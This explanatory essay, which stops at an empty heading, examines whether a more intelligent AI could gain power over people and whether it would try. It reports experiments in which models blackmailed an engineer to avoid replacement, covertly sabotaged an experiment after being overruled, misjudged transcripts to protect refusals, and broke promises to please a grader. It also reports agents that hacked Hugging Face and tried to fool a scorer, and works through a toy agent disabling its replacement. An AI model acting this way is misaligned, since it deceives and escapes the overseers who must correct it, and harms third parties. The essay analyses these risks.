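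## Whether greater intelligence brings power over people

A hostile AI could take over only if it could beat people in some kind of contest. The popular argument that it could is short:

1. Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI could become more intelligent than humans.
3. Therefore AI could come to dominate humans.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that greater intelligence generally brings dominance, whoever has it and whatever else they lack. People who make the argument rarely defend this premise directly. They mostly offer comparisons with apes, chess and the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

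### Gorillas and chimpanzees

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized the ape comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, and whether gorillas survive now depends on what humans do. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" and asks whether people could keep their autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. People endangered gorillas without needing to hate them, by hunting them for meat and clearing the forests for their own purposes.

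This comparison rests on a single case, a problem that *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises about the similar comparison with chimpanzees. Other animals of different intelligence also live side by side. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they share forests with, yet leopards kill them. Perhaps intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold that humans alone have crossed, but then it matters a good deal what that threshold was.

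Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans gained their lead over chimpanzees through language and through technology that each generation improves. Early humans presumably had much the same mental potential as people today, but they had no science and only simple tools. The enormous lead came later, as people pooled what they knew. Vinding describes this as a step from zero to one that nothing can repeat, because an AI that improved physics would be improving something people already have. He adds that people can use economics, computer science and game theory to understand much about minds more capable than their own, whereas a chimpanzee can understand nothing about a parliament.

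This seems right about the past, and it makes the comparison of people to helpless gorillas less convincing. But it is less reassuring about AI, because if humans became dominant by accumulating knowledge and cooperating in large numbers, AI systems are well placed to do the same. They learn from far more text than anyone could read, and developers can make as many copies of a trained system as their computers can run. Still, people have control over AI that gorillas never had over humans, since they design AI systems, decide how to train them and own the computers and electricity supply that the systems depend on.

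### Chess

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and today even the best human players have almost no chance against a good program. Pessimists think a contest with a more intelligent opponent would be similar, in that people could be confident they would lose even though they couldn't predict which move would beat them.

Vinding instead uses chess to compare the range of human skill with how far machines could exceed it. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' scores. An early beginner has about 300 points, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3,600. On these figures, the gap between a beginner and the champion is more than three times the gap between the champion and the best possible machine. Popular diagrams of intelligence show the opposite pattern, with the village idiot just below Einstein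 and AI far above both.

But with a 700-point gap, the champion still gets less than 2% of the points on average, counting a draw as half a point. A machine may not need to be much better than the best humans if a small advantage is enough to win nearly every time. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* develops this idea with the team video game Dota 2, in which ratings run from 0 to about 14,000 and an average player has 2,000 to 2,500. The essay assumes that each extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning. A top player in an average game would then have odds of about 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. On this view, an AI could win without extraordinary powers by consistently making slightly better decisions than its opponents.

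Greater intelligence wins games because their designers make everything except skill equal. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that in chess both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with identical pieces. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, like a chess player with a pawn or two against a full set, so being slightly better would not be enough to win.

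The review also points out that a human playing against a chess program can get about an even chance by running a copy of the program and playing its moves. Similarly, people facing a rogue AI could take advice from other AI systems, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. This argument is strong if rival companies' systems stay close in ability and the advisers are honest. Neither is certain, and in Karnofsky's scenario the advisers side against humans.

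### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The complaint about unequal resources does not apply to the conquest of the Americas, because the invaders started with very little. Daniel Kokotajlo makes the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post in which he stresses that he is not a historian. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had brought down an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor peace, captured him at their meeting, and then gave orders through him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers.

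Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents', and even while its members fight each other. He thinks the same could be true of an AI.

The small numbers are misleading, however. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a rival state that was already considering revolt. It would be almost as accurate to call the conquest a rebellion against the Aztecs that the Spanish joined and later seized control of. Pizarro also relied on allies, including some Inca generals.

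Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox swept through Mexico in 1520, killing people on both sides, and Cortés returned to find the Aztec chain of command in ruins. In Peru, an epidemic had already killed the previous emperor and most of the other leaders. Two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro reached the winner just after his victory. A commenter on the post argues that historians treat disease as the main cause, and that until the late 19th century Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, whose people had immunity to the same diseases.

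Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and suggested that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but he withdrew that suggestion after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of a plague or a civil war, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. But Afonso had better ships, and he wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than empires. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed to these conquests. It is hard to imagine Cortés winning in Mexico without his allies, and in Peru the epidemic created the division that Pizarro exploited. The commonly quoted estimate that Old World diseases killed 90% or more of the native population covers a far longer period than either campaign, so it overstates how weak the empires were when they fell.

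Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had come to arrest Cortés in 1520 and lost to him, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that the Spanish were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo attributes their success partly to technology and partly to diplomatic skill, which he thinks came from earlier conquests. He suggests that intelligence might give an AI the same advantage that experience gave the Spanish, but that is the claim in dispute. The conquests show that an outsider can gain power by offering one local faction help against another. Kokotajlo accordingly imagines people with AI advisers fighting other people, and the advisers ending up in charge.

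### Two meanings of intelligence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that someone once asked him to define intelligence, and he answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that by this definition Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Patel realised that he had defined intelligence as power.

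*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* deliberately defines intelligence as whatever allows you to choose what happens, even against active opposition. An AI more intelligent than all of humanity would then get its way by definition, so the essay says that the argument needs no further steps.

The argument is logically valid if intelligence is defined as the ability to get one's way against opposition. But the premise that AI could become more intelligent than humans then means that AI could become better than humanity at getting its way when humanity objects, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. A system's results in mathematics or programming would not establish this premise, because a system can be superb at both and have no influence over anything.

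Suppose instead that intelligence means skill at solving problems. The premise that AI could surpass people is then much easier to support, and is already true in some fields. But someone has to explain how the skill would turn into power. The AI would have to use it to get money, access, weapons or obedience before the people who already had these things could stop it. Arguments about superintelligence often use the problem-solving meaning in the evidence that AI is improving, and the other meaning in the conclusion. A reader who doesn't notice the change will find the conclusion more obvious than it is.

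### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* offers one possible version of the missing explanation, which relies on the number of AI systems rather than on superintelligence. He imagined systems that could do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can do, and no more.

Karnofsky's calculation compares the computation needed to train a system with the computation needed to run it. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as their computers allow. He took his estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, and that one copy would then need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy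 for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the same computation could run about 300 million copies for a year.

That would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Copies don't sleep, so at human speed they would work as many hours as more than a billion full-time employees. Karnofsky expected them to earn money, rent more computers and research ways to run more cheaply, until there were billions of copies. He asked readers to imagine an equally large population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

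The result depends heavily on both inputs. Karnofsky assumed a running cost one-tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and ten times as much training as her central estimate of what would be available in 2036, the year he chose for the example. He noted that using her central figures for both inputs would strengthen his point but make the event happen later. The table shows the results of changing one or both of his inputs.

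| Operations to train the system | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | About 300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | About 30 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | About 300,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | About 30,000 |

Three things have changed since 2022. First, AI systems trained with far fewer than 10³⁰ operations can now do a large part of a programmer's work. If human-level AI also needs much less training than Karnofsky assumed, it could arrive earlier than in his example, but the computers that trained it could run far fewer copies of it. Second, leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each task takes more computing power. Third, AI companies now own a great many computers for serving customers as well as for training, so the computing power used in a training run is no longer a good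 guide to how many copies they could run. The first two changes reduce his figure and the third increases it, so 300 million is not a reliable estimate.

The general picture is still popular in the industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei talks of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports him saying that this had not yet arrived and that everybody would know if it had, but objects that sufficiently capable and misaligned systems might be able to hide its arrival.

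Even the lowest figure in the table would be an alarming number of expert hackers. But the argument from numbers is hard to combine with the one from the conquests, because if 168 men could bring down the Inca empire, the size of a population is a poor guide to who wins. Millions of copies are also not quite like millions of people. They would coordinate easily, since they could exchange information instantly and might want the same thing (whether they would is a question about motives). But they would also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that exposed or disabled one copy might work on all of them. Karnofsky argued that competition between companies would not protect people if all the companies' AI systems cooperated. That is true, but it assumes a remarkable degree of cooperation.

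### The cleverest people seldom rule

Among humans, intelligence and power are only loosely related. Patel remarks that "the physicists are not running the world". In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work with you. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and strategy games such as Go are misleading because they reward only strategic reasoning. Understanding AI notes that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained no significant political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could pay for uranium enrichment and intercept enemy messages, so the politicians stayed in control.

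One of Patel's readers responded by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can still matter even if power also depends on charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. The scientists are also a slightly odd test, because most of them weren't trying to take power. Nothing obvious prevents an AI from having social skills as well. When someone else reposted Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter imagined thousands of cooperating copies of an AI with a great physicist's understanding and a successful politician's feel for people.

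Patel thinks groups matter more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a nation's average IQ strongly predicts its success. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore doubts that a single AI will outthink the world, and expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce. This makes a lone AI mastermind less plausible, but it would do little to reassure people whose employers, banks and suppliers had all lost to such companies.

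### Experiments, friction and specialists

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new life forms. Understanding AI doubts this, drawing on the early chapters of their book, where they argue that nobody can control how an AI turns out because developers grow it by a process too complicated to predict. Living things are also too complicated to predict, so an AI that wanted to redesign them would have to run experiments. These are slow and often fail, and greater intelligence would not make cells divide faster.

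In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that scientists predicted many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. That is true, but predicting that a machine is possible is much easier than writing instructions that work the first time. A better reply might be that a more intelligent researcher needs fewer experiments because it chooses them well. An AI could also run many experiments at once if it had laboratories. Intelligence would then shorten the work by an unknown amount, but the AI would still need equipment and staff, and people might notice.

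Societies are at least as hard to predict as cells. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan. His main example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and depended on informants, spies and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. A machine mastermind would also depend on people who lie, misunderstand and change their minds. Elkus notes that Uber and Lyft drivers have already colluded to make the companies' pricing software raise fares.

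Elkus concedes that this does not decisively refute the doom scenarios. Friction affects the defenders too, and a conqueror only needs to cope with it better than they do. Cortés did not foresee the uprising that drove him out of the Aztec capital, but he still won. But friction does make it unlikely that every step of a long secret plan would work. An AI that had to improvise would make mistakes, and some of them would alert people.

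Specialisation is another possible limit. A dedicated chess program easily beats a general chatbot at chess, and if the same is true of hacking, persuasion, engineering and strategy, no single AI will be best at everything that conquest requires. But general models have tended to improve at many tasks together, and a general AI can use a specialised program as a tool, as people do. The argument gives more reason to doubt that one AI could defeat all the others than to doubt that AI systems together could defeat people. Humans also specialise, and specialised AI systems could divide the work as an army does.

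### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for distinguishing skill from power. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they propose replacing intelligence with two concepts, capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do when given a task, and power is how much it can change in the world.

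dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes a diagram in which they contrast two accounts of how people might lose control. In the account they reject, more capable models more or less automatically become more powerful, so safety depends on keeping control of the models. In their own account, capability turns into power only if institutions allow it, so laws, incentives and company rules can prevent the change. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor similarly argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real power.

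Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI that improved its own design would still have no permission to trade, no laboratory and no authority over anyone. They expect their thesis to hold even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they think people can control AI without first solving alignment. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions matter here because an AI with only ordinary skill at forecasting and persuasion would be bad at conspiring against people.

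The writer Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes more from tools, including AI, than from biology, so better AI also raises human ability. That is a good answer as long as people can trust the tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to develop the idea, and a book is due in 2027. *At a glance* lists their later essays up to August 2026, including one on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers and another on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said AI already writes most code and the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something a person can answer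 for. AI has mostly shortened the writing. Mounk suggested that companies designed around AI from the start might need much less human judgement, and Narayanan called this a key disagreement with his and Kapoor's critics.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

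The distinction between capability and power is useful and would make many predictions of doom clearer. But the phrase "are (and should be)" combines a description with a recommendation. The limits last only while people maintain them, and companies have strong commercial reasons to give AI agents more money, accounts and authority. Some kinds of skill also bring power without anyone's permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, no institution had granted them access. However, the power they gained was small and temporary, far short of power over a government.

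### Acting without a body

According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that hackers and scammers already steal huge sums, break into important systems and blackmail people without being physically present. He was responding to the claim, often made by optimists, that software cannot overpower anyone because it has no hands.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how an AI could earn money by trading or selling research, and use it to rent servers under a customer's name. It could recruit people with threats or promises of good treatment once it was in charge. Somebody who receives sensible instructions and regular payments by email may never learn that the client is software. The AI could also operate robots and drones remotely, or arrange for factories to build them with a hidden means of control. Karnofsky thought one escaped system could start again on rented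 machines even if people kept human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers.

Nothing on this list needs new technology, except perhaps capable robots, and human criminals already do many of these things. But those criminals are trying to steal, and nobody has conquered a country entirely over the internet. More ambitious plans need more accomplices, who may talk, cheat or demand more money. Banks can freeze accounts, and landlords and police can visit a building. An AI could reduce these risks by working through a government that wanted its help, but it would then depend on that government, at least until it had its own forces.

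### Power stations and chips

An AI also depends on people. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that in anything like today's economy, an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself. Data centres take their electricity from a grid that people run and repair. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. At each stage, only a few companies know how to do the work, and much of their knowledge is unwritten and learned by engineers from each other on the job.

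A superintelligent AI might work all this out for itself, but it could not be sure until it had tried, and people could detect a secret chip factory much more easily than a secret intention. Capable robot hands would not be enough either, since most people have capable hands and cannot make a chip. The AI might instead control the people who have the skills. The post considers this much harder than persuading a small group of the AI's own choosing, because the experts live in many countries and work for different companies. It also acknowledges that an AI that did not care about surviving might destroy people anyway, although such an AI would have less reason to seek power.

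A commenter complained that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks partial solutions, such as stockpiling chips or leaving alone the regions that make them. An AI's dependence on people is also a better defence against extinction than against takeover. Engineers under an AI's rule could refuse to work, but they would need to know whom they were working for, and enough of them would have to refuse together. If chipmakers refused, it could take years to stop an AI, because it could keep running on the chips it had, whereas a data centre cut off from the grid would stop when its backup fuel ran out.

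## Whether an AI would try

In films, machines that turn on people tend to hate them or want to rule them. The computer in *2001* instead starts killing the crew after it learns that two of them plan to disconnect it, and it explains that the mission is too important for it to let them do so.

People who dismiss the danger usually have in mind a machine that hates people. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't determine what those goals are. Humans got both their intelligence and their goals from natural selection, which often favoured ancestors who dominated others. Machines don't evolve this way, so in his view they would want to dominate people only if somebody built them to. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument in Scientific American in 2019, and it was one of the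 most common arguments optimists made in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed.

Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, agrees that people imagine a machine uprising because they attribute human emotions and drives to machines. But he adds that a living thing can survive without any conscious desire to do so, and that a hypothetical AI that rewrote its own code to compete for resources might develop a similarly unconscious tendency towards self-preservation.

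The distinction between intelligence and motive is sound, and the best-known pessimists accept it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues, in what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will want to dominate people or, as Franzen infers, that it will value humanity's existence.

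The contrast between design and evolution is less clear than it sounds. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text by people, who did evolve, and then reward the behaviour they prefer, rather than writing out its motives line by line.

### Instrumental goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from interference. Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Such things are called instrumental goals because they help with almost any other aim. Money is a familiar human example, since someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found an orphanage will both want it.

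Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. An AI agent has a goal, and it chooses actions according to how much they are likely to further that goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, the agent will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and has more money, computing power and access.
3. It therefore has a reason to acquire these things and protect them.
4. People can switch it off or change its goal, and they want many of the same resources, so it also has a reason to reduce their control.
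5. If it is capable enough to succeed, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so, it will try.

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website online for a year. The site will be up 99% of the time if the agent is in charge and 95% of the time if it isn't. The agent learns of a 10% chance that the managers will replace it at the start of the year. If it does nothing, the expected uptime is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 95% = 98.6%.

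Now suppose the agent could secretly disable the managers' means of replacing it. The site will be up 99% of the time if they don't notice, and 95% if they do, because they will then remove the agent at once. If *p* is the chance that they notice, the expected uptime is 99 − 4*p* per cent, which is higher than 98.6% whenever *p* is below 10%.

The agent would resist the managers because doing so gives slightly higher expected uptime, not because it has feelings about them or fears death. The conclusion can easily change. If the managers were fairly likely to notice, the agent would do better to accept its replacement. If its goal counted disobedience as equal to losing half a percentage point of uptime, it would never be better off resisting, because it could gain at most 0.4 points. On the other hand, the site would still be down 1% of the time, which gives the agent a reason to seek spare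 servers, a bigger budget and other people's passwords. How far it would go depends on how determined it is to eliminate that 1%.

Stuart Russell's short version of the argument is that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. In a 2019 online debate, LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He is right about short tasks, but companies also want agents to run things indefinitely. He assumes that engineers can install safeguards reliably, but with current methods they can only reward obedient behaviour and then check what the model has learned. They cannot write a penalty for disobedience directly into its goals.

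### How strongly an AI would have to pursue its goal

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the case for doom depends on an especially strong sense of "having a goal". In this sense, a system always does whatever best serves one consistent ranking of outcomes, which economists call maximising a utility function. Such a system usually has reason to control anything that could affect the result, so even goals that look compatible can conflict. For example, somebody who wants everything to be red and somebody who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they would conflict if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

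A system can be goal-directed in a weaker sense if it tends to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace imagines a range of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also opens the windows. The most extreme keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. No real system could reach that extreme, because working out the best action in every situation would take an impossible amount of computation. A robot that followed a vast number of simple rules might tidy a house very reliably without ever looking for a new way to tidy or trying to improve itself.

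Grace also doubts that the market favours AI systems that pursue goals relentlessly. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If relentless pursuit of a goal tends to end badly, it should cause small disasters for customers before large ones, and customers will choose tamer systems.

The usual reply is that an AI could be dangerous well short of being a perfect maximiser. People are inconsistent, yet many of them accumulate money and power. Grace thinks that humans may not be far along the range but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. She also described a future in which most customers want systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. The market has since moved away from that future, and companies now train and sell agents because they keep working when the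 obvious route fails. Her more general point still holds, because nobody knows how much persistence would lead to disaster or how quickly training produces that much.

Amodei makes a related objection, that pessimists imagine an AI with one narrow goal, whereas real models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would pursue resources just as hard as one that wanted paperclips. That follows if the superintelligence is a consistent maximiser, an assumption Grace disputes. Some human motives, such as respect for other people's decisions, are not desires for more of anything.

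An AI whose goals are slightly wrong may not be dangerous either. People's values differ, and most people don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. Grace compares learning values to learning what faces look like. Image generators almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might, and an AI that learned human values equally well might be close enough to them to be safe. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' aims. Its real aims could be almost anything, and developers couldn't infer them from its good behaviour.

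### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In 2025 Anthropic published the best-known experiments on what models do when somebody threatens their goals. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main one. Researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The set-up left the model two real options, to accept its replacement or to blackmail the engineer.

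Researchers tested 16 AI models across several scenarios. In one, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In the most extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cause an executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

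These results look like the instrumental argument on a small scale, but the researchers had deliberately removed options that, as they pointed out, a model in a real office would usually have. They also called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". A sceptic might add that an affair, a threat and an inbox of revealing emails make an obvious thriller plot, which a model trained on fiction may simply have continued. So the 96% is not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its user. The sceptic's explanation is only partly reassuring, because an agent playing a villain with real tools could do real harm.

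According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. The company thinks the earlier behaviour came mostly from what the models had learned before safety training. Most of that safety training consisted of conversations, and it did little to change how the models behaved as agents. This weakens the argument from missing drives, because Claude had learned to resist replacement even though nobody designed it to.

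Anthropic also found that the reasons in the training examples mattered more than the actions. In tests with several kinds of temptation, examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also thought through its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement with far less data from examples in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, which is encouraging because those examples barely resembled the tests. Good behaviour learned from scenes much like the tests may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenes and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

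*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers overrule it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and interfered openly, without permission, in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never acted secretly, but each interfered openly at least twice.

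In another experiment, models judged transcripts in which a different model had refused an order on ethical grounds. Each judge had to say whether that model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. When Claude Mythos Preview was told that the developer would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong answer in 86% of 90 attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure was 17%. Mythos Preview usually declined to judge when explicitly given that option, but it still gave the wrong answer 4% of the time.

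The models in these experiments mostly seemed to be protecting something they considered right, such as another model's refusal to help with mass surveillance. They were not seeking power or trying to survive, and Amodei's description of complicated, humanlike motives fits them well. But people would also lose control to an AI that overruled them for admirable reasons, and that loss of control might be harder to notice or oppose.

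Lynch and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a ranking, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models. They also can't rule out that the models recognised they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs. In related work, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so some of the good behaviour in such tests may depend on the model knowing it is being tested.

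### Learning to please the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model may learn from this to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

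In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

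| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model kept or broke its promise largely according to which choice it predicted would score well, and the same pattern appeared in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. A model that cared about honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise however the grader would score it.

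Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models again increasingly chose the grader's preference over those of users and OpenAI's leaders. The results changed much less when the documents described users and leaders as disagreeing and did not mention the grader. The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In another, it was 15, compared with 2.

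All the evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model, on short programming tasks and without the safety training a public release would normally get. The researchers also had to adjust the invented documents many times before the method worked reliably. The result is still important because it shows how a model could give the right answers in training for the wrong reason.

Højmark and colleagues worry about what a model that wanted only a high score would do when no grader was present, or when it could take over the scoring itself. Some models might also please the grader for another reason, such as to avoid changes to their goals. The method can't distinguish these from models that want high scores for their own sake.

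### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked a real company to do well on a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it did not intend to release. Each agent had to work alone, without internet access, to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. The cyber safeguards that normally protect the public were off, as is usual in such tests. About 1,200 agents began to communicate and cooperate without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

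OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat. They then worried that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

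Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible, according to the programmer Simon Willison. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff started shutting down the test runs. OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It announced its role on 21 July and restricted access to the research model. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

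The agents' reasoning offers much evidence about their motives. Some abandoned their own tasks to gather access and credentials because these might be useful to the group later, which were instrumental goals nobody had asked them to pursue. Agents often recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment, but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing it. Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

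The agents also tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt and his fellow investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the investigators had six days, looked mostly at one week of activity, and relied on AI agents, including a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. The investigators don't think the model misled them, but they can't be certain.

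Pinker and LeCun were right that AI would lack a drive to dominate, but the agents still attacked a company because it seemed to be an obstacle to a better score.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

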